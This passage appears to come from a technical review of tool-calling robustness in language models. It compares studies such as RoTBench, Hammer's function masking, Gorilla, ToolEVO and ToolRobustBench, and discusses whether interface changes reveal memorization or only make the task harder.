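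At the slight level, the models had a different weakness, sometimes choosing the right tool but correcting its misspelled name. For example, GPT-3.5 had to call `predOict_aTge` but wrote `predict_age`, which was not on the list. Such corrections account for 29 of GPT-3.5's 86 wrong selections at this level (34%) and 14 of GPT-4's 48 (29%). If we count the corrected names as right, GPT-4 scores 83.8% at the slight level, higher than its clean score. Software that requires an exact name would still reject these calls.

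These errors resemble the legacy calls in the previous section, since the model writes a familiar name instead of the listed one. But here the model can recover the familiar name from the prompt, whereas an agent that writes `click` when the prompt lists `press` must get the word from somewhere else. Calls to nonexistent tools are therefore weak evidence of narrow training unless the name comes from the training traces. Across all levels, Ye and colleagues counted 50 hallucinated tools for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4, compared with 65 for the second ToolLLaMA and none for the second NexusRaven.

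Two other results limit what we can conclude from the test. Even the students passed the content-filling stage in only 74% of clean cases, so some requests or reference answers were probably open to dispute. When GPT-4 received the first two turns of an interaction as worked examples, its average content-filling score rose by 22.9 points, but its scores varied more between levels, so the examples did little for robustness.

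### The same test on newer models

All six models date from 2023, so those scores are out of date. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, October 2026) reports a rerun with newer and mostly smaller models. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B before and after further training with ToolRL, a public recipe for reinforcement learning on 3,920 tool-calling examples. They also tested the original models with neutral names, replacing every tool name with an identifier such as `function_01` and then applying each level's noise to the identifier. The scores are for content filling, the strictest of the three stages.

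| Model and names | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before ToolRL | 39.0 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after ToolRL | 40.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 22.9 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before ToolRL, neutral names | 33.3 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before ToolRL | 53.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 32.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after ToolRL | 42.9 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |
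| Qwen3.5-4B, before ToolRL, neutral names | 42.9 | 37.1 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 34.3 |

With the four corrupted levels pooled, Qwen2.5-3B lost 7.3 points before ToolRL and 6.7 after, and Qwen3.5-4B lost 17.0 before and 14.5 after. The extra training lowered Qwen3.5-4B's scores at every level but did not make the model more sensitive to names. The confidence intervals are about ±9 points for the clean and union levels and ±6 for the others, so small differences between cells mean little.

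Replacing the real tool names with neutral ones lowered both general models' scores on the clean list, by 6 and 10 points, because the models lost a helpful clue. At the heavy level, neutral names raised both scores by 10 points, because the shuffled names had been misleading the models. Both models therefore relied on tool names before ToolRL training began.

GPT-4 scored 40.0 on content filling with clean names and 30.5 at the union level. The far smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 53.3 and 28.6. The prompts and call formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but progress seems to have raised only the clean score. Tajdini and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the largest current models would do.

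They found a similar pattern on BFCL when they put typos in the request, added lookalike tools, or added a cheaper or faster equivalent under a new name while the costlier or slower tool kept the familiar name. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy gap was 29.8 points before ToolRL and 32.7 after, and Qwen3.5-4B's was 10.2 before and 8.4 after. Nearly all of Qwen3.5-4B's gap comes from requests that never mention cost or speed, where the checker still counts the costlier tool as wrong even though a user who stated no preference might not care.

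ToolRL is a lenient test of the shortcut view, though. Tajdini and colleagues list it among the recipes that replace names with random strings during training, and this training may already have discouraged the habit that Gu and colleagues found in trace-trained agents.

### Reworded requests and longer tool lists

General models also lose accuracy when every tool keeps its name. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) changed 200 BFCL items in two ways. In the first, a language model reworded the request without changing its meaning, and one of the two researchers checked 50 of the rewordings by hand. In the second, the request stayed the same and the tool list grew from an average of 2.7 tools to 5.6. To make the new tools, one model wrote variants of the request, a second model wrote a tool for each variant, and a filter removed any tool that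 duplicated an original.

They tested nine of the strongest models on the leaderboard in January 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct calls for eight of them.

| Model | Original | Reworded request | Enlarged tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
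| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

The ninth model is Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its published accuracies are identical to GPT-4o-mini's and do not match the percentage drops printed beside them, so either the accuracies or the drops are probably misprinted.

Rewording the request lowers scores much more than enlarging the tool list does, but most of that drop comes from how the answers are scored. In one item, the user asks about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the checker accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The reworded request has "Miami,FL", so models write "Miami, FL" and fail. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70–90% of the errors were mismatched parameter values, and they attribute most of the failures to the evaluation.

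Qwen2.5-72B made 5 errors on the original requests and 30 on the reworded ones. If 70–90% of those 30 were acceptable values that the checker didn't recognize, only 3 to 9 were real errors, and the drop nearly disappears. Some of the mismatches were probably real mistakes, so this rough estimate is the most generous reading.

The losses from the longer list are smaller, between 1 and 7.5 points, and more convincing. Depending on the model, 23% to 56% of the errors were wrong function choices and 23% to 71% were wrong parameter values. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini also produced malformed calls, which made up 26% and 33% of their errors. But these percentages are based on few cases, since Qwen2.5-72B's net loss was only two requests. Some of the errors are debatable. One model, asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, called a function that returns the whole league table, which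 would contain the answer.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor did not test a narrowly fine-tuned caller, but they found that a capable general model can lose several points when a few related tools are added. A tester should therefore expect at least as large a drop from a fine-tuned caller before blaming its training.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Presentation affects a model's choices most visibly when several tools would do the job equally well. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five functions from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. Any function in a group could answer any of that group's 100 requests. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every function came first once. A model with no preference would use each of the K = 5 functions for a fifth of its calls. They measured the distance from this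 ideal as

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|,

where Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to function i. If one function gets half the calls, another a fifth and the other three a tenth each, δ is ½(0.3 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.3. A model that always uses the same function scores 0.8. The same formula with Pᵢ as the share of calls to the i-th place on the list gives the bias towards a position.

Across the seven models, bias towards particular functions ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and bias towards positions in the tool list ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3-235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. ToolLLaMA, the only specialist tool caller of the seven, scored 0.28 and 0.39, within the range of the general models on both measures. Choosing a tool by its place on the list counts as an interface shortcut, and the general models did this without narrow training.

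Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text of each part of the interface and measured how far the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 shifted, using the same kind of distance. Scrambling everything had the largest effect. For Gemini, scrambling only the descriptions of tools and parameters shifted the choices by 0.45, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular functions shifted them by 0.34. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less regular effect.

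Blankenstein and colleagues found that models' choices moved more with tools' descriptions than with their names. This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who concluded that models rely mainly on names and therefore left the descriptions unchanged. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In RoTBench, most tools do different things, so a false name can lead a model to a tool that cannot do the job. When a model chooses among five interchangeable weather services, the names give it little reason to prefer one, and the services differ in their descriptions. Both studies tested GPT-3.5, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that its choices also moved more with descriptions, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference.

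Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, edited tool descriptions to make models call the tools more often. With some edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used a tool up to ten times as often as with its original description, although the tool itself had not changed. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as a check on larger ones. They concluded that a description is an unreliable basis for choosing a tool, because nothing ensures that it matches what the tool does.

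As with the outdated description in the first section, such an edit can mislead only a caller that uses descriptions, so a change in the caller's choice is closer to evidence against memorization than for it.

The preference need not reduce accuracy in either study, since the competing tools can all do the job. It becomes an error when a test contains two suitable tools but accepts only one, as with the cheaper equivalents that Tajdini and colleagues added. Blankenstein and colleagues also found that models can often recognize every suitable tool while favouring one. When they asked Qwen3-14B to list the tools that could answer a request, 99.6% of those it listed were suitable, although it missed 11% of the suitable ones. Having software pick at random from that list removed most of GPT-4.1 mini's bias.

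Some of these preferences may come from ordinary training data. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens that repeated the documentation of one language-identification function. The function's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, then stayed almost flat and ended at 12.8%. That is below the 20% of an even split, so exposure alone did not make it the most-called function. But the rise suggests that the two explanations overlap. A general model may have habits from pretraining that resemble those a trace-trained agent gets from its traces, but spread over far more names.

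### Larger losses after narrow training

The shortcut view is needed only if a fine-tuned caller loses more accuracy than it did before training when the presentation of its tools changes. The loss was roughly no larger after ToolRL training, but the before-and-after comparison by Gu and colleagues showed that it was larger after trace training. In SciWorld, Qwen3-8B lost 7 points to new names before trace training and 23 after. The trained model started from a higher score, but scaling up the 7 points in proportion gives only about 10. General sensitivity leaves the other 13 points unexplained.

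Ye and colleagues' remedy, RoTTuning, supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-4 write new requests modelled on the 105 test requests and discarded near-copies, which left 4,077. GPT-4 then solved these with clean tools, producing 12,247 training steps. They converted 10,500 of the steps to the corrupted interfaces, added them to the clean ones, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the combined set. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the clean steps only. These are the two models' tool-selection scores.

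| Training data | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean steps only | 74.3 | 65.2 | 61.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Clean and corrupted steps | 76.2 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 65.2 | 63.8 |

From clean to union, the first model lost 34 points and the second lost 12. Both started from the same Llama 2 and learned from the same teacher, so a weakness common to all language models cannot explain the difference, though it may explain the 12 points that remain. Some of the improvement is specific to the test, because the model was trained on the same kinds of noise it was tested on. When Ye and colleagues trained on clean steps plus medium noise only, the model did no better at the heavy level (49.5) than the one trained without noise, though it improved at the union level (51.4). They did not report Llama 2's scores before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether training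 on clean traces increased the original model's sensitivity or merely failed to reduce it.

Renaming tools to synonyms gives the clearest evidence that general sensitivity is not a full explanation, because the new names still indicate what the tools do. When Tajdini and colleagues renamed WebShop's `search` and `click` to `find` and `press`, AgentLM-7B's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. General models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini kept most or all of their scores when Gu and colleagues made a similar change. In the earlier comparison, AgentLM collapsed with `query` and `select`, while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 kept most of their gains with `find` and `press`. Since AgentLM collapses with either pair, the choice of synonyms does not explain why the newer models held up.

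## The view that narrow training data is the cause

When two action names changed in WebShop, AgentLM lost nearly everything it had gained from training. Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which were trained on about eleven times as many WebShop traces, kept most of their gains. A third explanation for brittle callers is narrow training data, with too few tools, a single naming style or interfaces that never change. On this view, fine-tuning can teach a model to use tools in general. According to both this view and the interface view, a model will learn a shortcut when its data reward one. But if narrow data is the cause, the same training method with more varied data should also produce a caller that copes with a changed interface and performs better with tools it has never seen.

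### Training with the documentation in the prompt

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early claim that a fine-tuned caller could keep up with changing tools. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write code that loads machine-learning models from the public collections TorchHub, TensorFlow Hub and Hugging Face. The training data covered 1,645 such calls, and GPT-4 wrote ten user requests for each. In one version of the training, the prompt also included the documentation for the correct call, after the words "Use this API documentation for reference".

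Patil and colleagues concluded that this version of Gorilla adapts to documentation that changes after training. Their evidence was a single request, to remove the background from an image, with two edits to the documentation. Gorilla originally wrote a call that loads `fcn_resnet50` from the repository `pytorch/vision`. When the documentation instead named the larger model `fcn_resnet101`, or a repository belonging to NVIDIA, Gorilla used the new name. Patil and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for a larger set of changed documents, and both new names are real ones that may have appeared in Gorilla's training data.

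Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence, although the documentation did not change. The table shows the percentage of correct calls for two versions of Gorilla.

| Documentation in training | Documentation at test time | TorchHub | Hugging Face | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59.1 | 71.7 | 83.8 |
| None | Correct call | 54.8 | 45.6 | 82.9 |
| Correct call | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
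| Correct call | Correct call | 67.2 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| Correct call | Best match from a keyword search | 40.3 | 17.0 | 41.9 |

The version that never saw documentation in training recited calls from memory. It could do this because the researchers split the data by pairs of request and call, so the test set had new requests but mostly the same calls as the training set. Giving this version the correct documentation made it worse, by 26 points on Hugging Face. The version that had documentation in training could not write a single correct call without it. Its accuracy also fell steeply when the documentation came from a keyword search, which often returns the documentation of the wrong call. This suggests that it followed whatever the prompt contained.

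A caller that copies from the documentation in its prompt should also copy from edited documentation, so the claim that Gorilla adapts to documentation changes is plausible. Copying is easy here, though, because each document has a field with the complete call. GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning on this data, scored 66.3 on TorchHub and 95.0 on TensorFlow Hub when it received the correct document, about the same as Gorilla. The experiment shows that the contents of the training prompts determine whether a model learns to use documentation or to do without it. It does not test whether a model can choose between several tools by reading their descriptions.

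### Uneven scores and unfamiliar names

Later callers had tool definitions in their training prompts and still did much better on some tests than on others. Lin and colleagues, who developed Hammer, started from this pattern and compared three specialist callers on five benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter xLAM had the highest BFCL score of the three, 79.4, but scored only 57.5 on Nexus Raven, a set of 318 requests over 65 functions. OpenFunctions-v2, a successor to Gorilla, scored 91.1 on Seal-Tools and 51.3 on Tool-Alpaca, two benchmarks with simulated tools. Lin and colleagues argued that callers do well on benchmarks whose tool definitions use names similar to those in the callers' training data.

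The scores alone do not establish this. BFCL reports accuracy, while the other benchmarks report F1, which balances the share of a model's calls that are right against the share of reference calls that it makes. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty. GPT-4, for example, scored 91.6 on Nexus Raven but 66.7 on Tool-Alpaca. xLAM scored 34 points below GPT-4 on Nexus Raven but 7 points above it on the harder part of API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-use dialogues. So xLAM is specifically weak on Nexus Raven, but unfamiliar subject matter could explain this just as well as unfamiliar names could.

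Lin and colleagues tested the effect of names directly on Seal-Tools, which has more than 4,000 automatically generated tools. They replaced all function and parameter names in the test with random strings and kept the descriptions, which contained everything needed to use the tools. The performance of xLAM-1B-fc, a small xLAM model, dropped "significantly", and Hammer's dropped much less. Both results are shown in a chart, without numbers in the text. The 2024 preprint describes the problem as models being misled by naming conventions. The abstract of the conference version, *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Model via Function Masking* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2025), calls it over-fitting.

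This test is not enough to diagnose over-fitting, because general models also lose accuracy when names stop being informative, as Tajdini and colleagues found with neutral names. A fair comparison would include xLAM's base model, tested with the same masked names. Hammer cannot serve as that control because its training included the same kind of random names.

The result also complicates the idea that xLAM's data contained too few tools. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) lists 3,673 tools and 60,000 tasks for APIGen, the collection that supplied xLAM's training set, which is far more tools than the handful of actions in a typical agent environment. But the data lacked variety within each tool. A tool appears in about 16 examples on average, presumably under the same name each time, so a model can learn to rely on the name instead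 of the description.

Lin and colleagues describe three ways in which names can mislead a model. A function in the test may have the same name as one in training but do something else, as with the two versions of `fetch_data` in the first section. A parameter may keep its name while its meaning changes. For example, a model that has learned to write `timeout` as a whole number of seconds may keep doing so when the new tool requires a string such as "10s". An unfamiliar naming style, such as `GetWeather` where the training data had `get_weather`, may also make a small model less confident. These are illustrations rather than observed errors, so they don't show how often each happens.

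### Masking the names during training

Their remedy is *function masking*, which replaces function and parameter names with random strings during training. Suppose the weather tool also has an optional parameter `days`, which sets the number of days to forecast and defaults to 1. Masking changes a training example in four steps.

1. A random string replaces the function's name, so `get_weather` becomes, say, `qx_71b`.
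2. Random strings also replace the parameter names `city`, `date` and `days`.
3. A random value replaces the default of `days` and moves into that parameter's description.
4. The same replacements apply to the recorded call, which is the text that the model must learn to write.

The model then reads this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "qx_71b",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a city on a given date.",
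  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "t4m": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city."},
      "zu8": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD."},
      "b0k": {"type": "integer", "description": "Number of days to forecast. Default: 6."}
    },
    "required": ["t4m", "zu8"]
  }
}
```

For the question about Oslo, the model has to produce

```json
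{"name": "qx_71b", "arguments": {"t4m": "Oslo", "zu8": "2027-03-14"}}
```

Without the fourth step, the model would learn to write `get_weather` even though the prompt lists `qx_71b`, which is the habit that masking should prevent. Randomizing the default has a similar purpose. A model that has learned that forecasts usually cover one day would be wrong about this tool, and only the description gives the correct default.

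The softmax calculation from the section on the interface view shows why this should help. In that calculation, training added 4 points to the score of the name `get_weather`. If every example has a new random name, training can't add those points to any single name. To reach the same probability of 0.999, it has to raise the score for a fitting description from 3 to 7. When a tester later renames the tool `fetch_forecast`, the new name gets all 7 points, the old name gets none, and the probability stays at 0.999 instead of falling to 0.27.

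Masking does not force a model to read a tool's description when an example lists only one tool, because the model can copy the name. Masking also gives the model no practice in using informative names, which are often the quickest clue in a real interface.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on Seal-Tools for one epoch, varying the share of masked examples, then tested it on Seal-Tools and API-Bank. Masking a large share slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, whose tools were new to the model. They show the effect only in a chart. The slower learning might have disappeared with more than one epoch of training.

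### How much of Hammer's gain comes from masking

Hammer-7B, which Lin and colleagues built on Qwen2, scored 83.9 on BFCL. On the other benchmarks, its average F1 for functions and arguments together was 76.2, compared with 59.8 for Qwen2-7B before fine-tuning and 78.8 for GPT-4. Most of the improvement was in the arguments. The average F1 for function names alone rose only from 85.9 to 89.7, so Qwen2-7B was already good at choosing a function.

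Hammer and xLAM have different base models, so Lin and colleagues also applied the Hammer recipe to DeepSeek-Coder, the family of code models xLAM was built on. The table gives F1 for functions and arguments together for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-Coder, untrained | xLAM | DeepSeek-Coder with the Hammer recipe | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, easier part | 56.7 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 84.8 |
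| API-Bank, harder part | 39.6 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| Tool-Alpaca | 20.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Seal-Tools | 65.5 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Nexus Raven | 46.5 | 57.5 | 83.4 | 91.6 |
| Average | 45.7 | 67.7 | 74.9 | 78.8 |

xLAM beat its own base model on every benchmark, by 11 points even on Nexus Raven. Its training therefore transferred to new tools, and its low score there reflects a smaller gain rather than damage. The Hammer recipe added 26 points on Nexus Raven and 16 on Seal-Tools, but lost 4 to 6 points on API-Bank. At 1.3 billion parameters, the recipe beat xLAM by 4 points on average, with its largest gain again on Nexus Raven.

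The base model and the main training data are the same, so neither can explain the difference. But the recipe includes another change besides masking. Lin and colleagues had noticed that training on xLAM's data made models worse at declining to call a tool when none was suitable, so they took 7,500 examples, removed the correct function from the list and changed the answer to an empty list.

This is a clear case of narrow data causing a fault, since a model trained only on examples with a suitable tool is never taught to decline. In a further test with 10,000 examples in total, raising the share with no suitable tool made the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model better at declining and worse at calling functions. Overall results were best when such examples made up about 10% of the data, close to the share in Hammer's full training set.

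The added examples may also have made Hammer more robust to new names. A caller that writes `get_weather` after every question about weather does well as long as the tool is on the list. When the tool is missing and the right answer is an empty list, that habit produces a large loss, so the model has to compare the request with the available tools even if the names are never masked. The DeepSeek-Coder runs combine masking with the added examples, so separating the two effects would require one model trained with masking alone and another with the added examples alone.

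The runs that varied the masking share come closest to isolating the effect of masking, because they used only Seal-Tools data. They provide evidence that masking helps on API-Bank, but they did not include tests on a masked interface or one with synonyms.

A later ablation of a different use of masking showed a small benefit. In *ToolPRM*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) left the caller, the 1.5-billion-parameter Hammer2.1, unchanged and trained a second model to judge its calls as it writes them. The caller proposes several function names, then several ways of filling in each parameter. The judge scores each proposal, and a search keeps the best. The team trained one judge on data with some of the names masked and another on unmasked data, then tested both with the caller on four BFCL categories.

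| System | Average BFCL accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hammer2.1-1.5B alone | 82.79 |
| With a judge trained without masking | 84.90 |
| With a judge trained with masking | 85.61 |

Masking accounts for 0.71 of the 2.82 points that the judge adds. In three of the four categories, scores move in half-point steps, which is consistent with 200 requests per category, so masking's gain in each is one or two requests. Gains this small could be due to chance, although masking helped in all four categories.

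The experiment is a poor test of whether masking protects a caller from new names, because the caller had already gone through Hammer's training and BFCL's names were unchanged. On an unchanged interface, a model that relies on names should do about as well as one that reads descriptions, so even very effective masking might add less than a point. The result does show that masking is not a general way to raise accuracy.

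### Gains on tools outside the training data

If narrow data cause brittleness, training on many kinds of tools should help a model use tools it has not seen. Zhang and Zhu collected 3,571 working web services from 40 countries, with 17,540 tasks in 29 languages. They divided the data by service, so many of the tools in the test set do not occur in training. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model on 15,790 tasks raised its F1 for complete calls on this test from 42.7 to 90.3. However, the documentation followed the same layout in training and testing, and the same models generated the requests and answers for both.

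Four fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models all improved on Nexus Raven, Seal-Tools and Tool-Alpaca, which are a harder test because other researchers wrote them. The table shows precision before and after training for the models that gained most and least on Nexus Raven.

| Model | Measure | Nexus Raven | Seal-Tools | Tool-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Choosing the tool | 64.8 → 90.6 | 65.9 → 89.9 | 59.0 → 77.1 |
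| | Complete call | 49.7 → 60.0 | 58.4 → 76.2 | 40.1 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Choosing the tool | 82.1 → 84.2 | 80.8 → 89.3 | 68.6 → 73.1 |
| | Complete call | 59.3 → 64.2 | 68.2 → 76.2 | 41.6 → 48.7 |

These gains are evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than the names in the training data, because the outside benchmarks have their own tools. They do not measure robustness to a changed interface, because the tools, their names, the documentation style and the requests all change at once. Nobody renamed a tool and kept its task, so the effect of a new name on accuracy cannot be calculated. A model could improve on all three benchmarks and still fail if a service from its training data changed its name.

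Some of the improvement may also come from learning to write calls properly. The two models in the table started far apart on Seal-Tools but reach similar scores after training, as one would expect if the weaker model had mainly corrected a general fault. The results also cover only precision, which ignores calls that a model fails to make, so a more cautious model can raise its precision without finding more of the right tools.

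The language part of the experiment tests narrowness more directly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an F1 of 54.2 for complete calls on the non-English test requests. Training on the English tasks alone raised it to 79.6, and training on all languages raised it to 88.8. Most of the gain therefore transferred from English, and adding the other languages raised F1 by another 9 points. Some of that difference could come from the amount of data, since the English-only models were not trained on the roughly 30% of tasks that are in other languages.

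The same study reports a less favourable result for Hammer outside its developers' own tests. On the new test set, without further training, Hammer2.0-7B had an F1 of 44.9 for complete calls and Hammer2.1-7B had 32.8, compared with 53.8 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a general code model of the same size. Only 21% of Hammer2.1-7B's answers had the required JSON layout, so the unfamiliar output format may explain part of its low score.

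Varied names are not always necessary for transfer, either. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 learned WebShop from traces with a single set of action names and still worked with new ones. If the lack of variety in names were the only cause of brittleness, their performance would have collapsed. The base model and the number of traces must matter too.

### Training on tools that change

In Gorilla's examples, the documentation changed and the model had to follow it. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse problem, where a tool changes but the prompt still contains the old documentation. Its test has seven sets of questions about data such as flights, coffee prices and Airbnb listings. The model answers them by calling tools that load and search a database. GPT-4 rewrote the tools' names, parameters and response formats to make two new versions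 of the tool server.

For example, the prompt describes a tool called `LoadDB` with the parameter `DBName`. A model that calls it on a changed server gets an error message with an example and a notice that `InitializeDatabase`, which takes the parameter `DatabaseName`, has replaced the tool. The model can recover by copying the new names from the message.

Chen and colleagues trained models on such recoveries with a method called ToolEVO. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which the model tries several possible next calls at each step, follows some of them to the end and learns which ones tend to lead to a correct answer. When a call fails, the model proposes corrections. After it succeeds with a new tool, it can add a description of that tool to its own prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 of the successful attempts, with the mistakes and corrections left in.

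For comparison, a second copy of each model was trained on traces collected by the same search from a server whose tools matched the documentation. The table gives the average percentage of easy questions answered correctly. Only the ToolEVO models were trained on the first changed server, and no model was trained on the second.

| Model | Server matches the prompt | First changed server | Second changed server |
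|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no trace training | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama3-8B, unchanging tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, no trace training | 48.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, unchanging tools | 68.8 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 |

Training on unchanging tools raised Llama 3's score by 35 points when the server matched the prompt, but by 10 on the second changed server. For Qwen2, the gain shrank from 21 points to 5. The ToolEVO models lost about 5 points between the same two servers, and did about as well as the models trained on unchanging tools when the server matched the prompt. On the hard questions, the Llama 3 model trained on unchanging tools fell from 29.5 to 9.0, while the ToolEVO model fell from 30.3 to 28.3.

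This is the best-controlled evidence for the narrow-data view. Both copies started from the same model, worked on the same kinds of question and learned from traces from the same search procedure. Only the tools differed, so fine-tuning on traces does not necessarily leave a caller unable to handle changed tools. Ye and colleagues' RoTTuning, which added corrupted interfaces to the training data, also supports this view.

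ToolEVO teaches a fairly specific skill, though. GPT-4 produced both changed servers, and the error messages on both name the replacement. The model learns to follow these messages over the documentation and try again. A server that returned only "unknown function" would be much harder to handle. When Chen and colleagues removed the step that writes new descriptions into the prompt, Llama 3's score on the second changed server fell from 61.6 to 55.4. Without the training on correcting ordinary mistakes in calls, it fell to 41.7, still twice the score of the model trained on unchanging tools.

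In separate tests of each kind of change with Llama 3 models, new parameter names did more harm than new function names, and new response formats did the least harm. The performance of the model trained on unchanging tools fluctuated more than that of the others.

It is less clear that the failures reflect memorization. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on unchanging tools makes a model rely too much on the tool descriptions in its prompt, which is almost the opposite of an interface shortcut, where the model ignores them. The prompt also contains three worked examples with the old names, and Llama 3 lost 25 points on the second changed server without any training on traces. A trained model that keeps calling `LoadDB` may be repeating a habit from its traces or following the prompt. Updating the documentation in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but every prompt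 in the study described the old tools.

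## Do the tests detect memorization or only make the task harder?

Whenever a model scores lower after an interface change, the cause is uncertain, as it was with the ToolEVO failures, because memorization is only one of several things that can lower a score. A tester has to meet four conditions to attribute the drop to memorization.

| Condition | What a loss could mean without it |
|---|---|
| The interface still identifies the right tool | Nobody could have solved the task |
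| The reference answer fits the new interface | The checker rejected a correct call |
| The parser accepts equivalent notations | The model made the right choice but wrote the call in another style |
| The same model barely loses accuracy before fine-tuning | The change makes the task harder for any model |

The first three conditions establish that the model made a real mistake, and the fourth connects the mistake with fine-tuning. In practice, the untrained model usually loses something too, so the useful figure is the *excess gap*:

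excess gap = accuracy gap after fine-tuning − accuracy gap before fine-tuning

When Gu and colleagues renamed the actions in SciWorld, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 7 points without trace training and by 23 points with it, an excess gap of 16 points. Many tests don't allow this calculation because they omit the untrained version of a fine-tuned caller or include no fine-tuned caller.

### What general models lose

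Testing only general models can still show how much harder each change makes the task. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven such models, none narrowly fine-tuned, on 16 simulated tools with fixed outputs, in areas such as weather, routes and customer support. It applied 14 kinds of change, sorted into four groups, to 48 tasks at three strengths.

Interface changes rename the tools, make their descriptions vaguer or make neighbouring tools look more alike. Request changes make the user's wording indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory. Runtime changes simulate timeouts and partial results, so the model has to judge what happened and whether to retry. Output changes damage the result a tool returns, so the model has to recover the original answer from it. The table gives the percentage of successful tasks.

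| Model | Unchanged | Interface | Request | Runtime | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 96.8 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 92.6 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.4 | 85.6 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 90.0 | 74.8 | 63.7 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.7 | 95.8 | 78.3 | 61.6 | 31.9 |
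| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 42.0 |
| Mean | 97.9 | 91.8 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 45.5 |

Interface changes lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by about 4 points from the 100% it scored on the unchanged tasks for that group. The model seems to improve only because its overall unchanged score averages four sets of runs, one for each group, and it scored 75% on the unchanged tasks for the tool-output group.

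Interface changes lowered scores the least for every model. The average was 93.0% with new tool names, which ranged from readable aliases to strings resembling internal codes, and 92.7% with vaguer descriptions. At the greatest strength, the interface changes as a group lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 93.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 80.6%.

The changes that reduce performance most are also the least informative about memorization. They damage the tool's result, which reaches the model after it has chosen a tool and written the call, so a caller that had memorized the tool's name would have no special reason to fail at that point. Interface changes caused only a small loss, but Zheng and colleagues tested no fine-tuned callers, so this doesn't show that such callers avoid memorization. The loss of about 6 points for strong general models is a rough estimate of the effect of difficulty alone.

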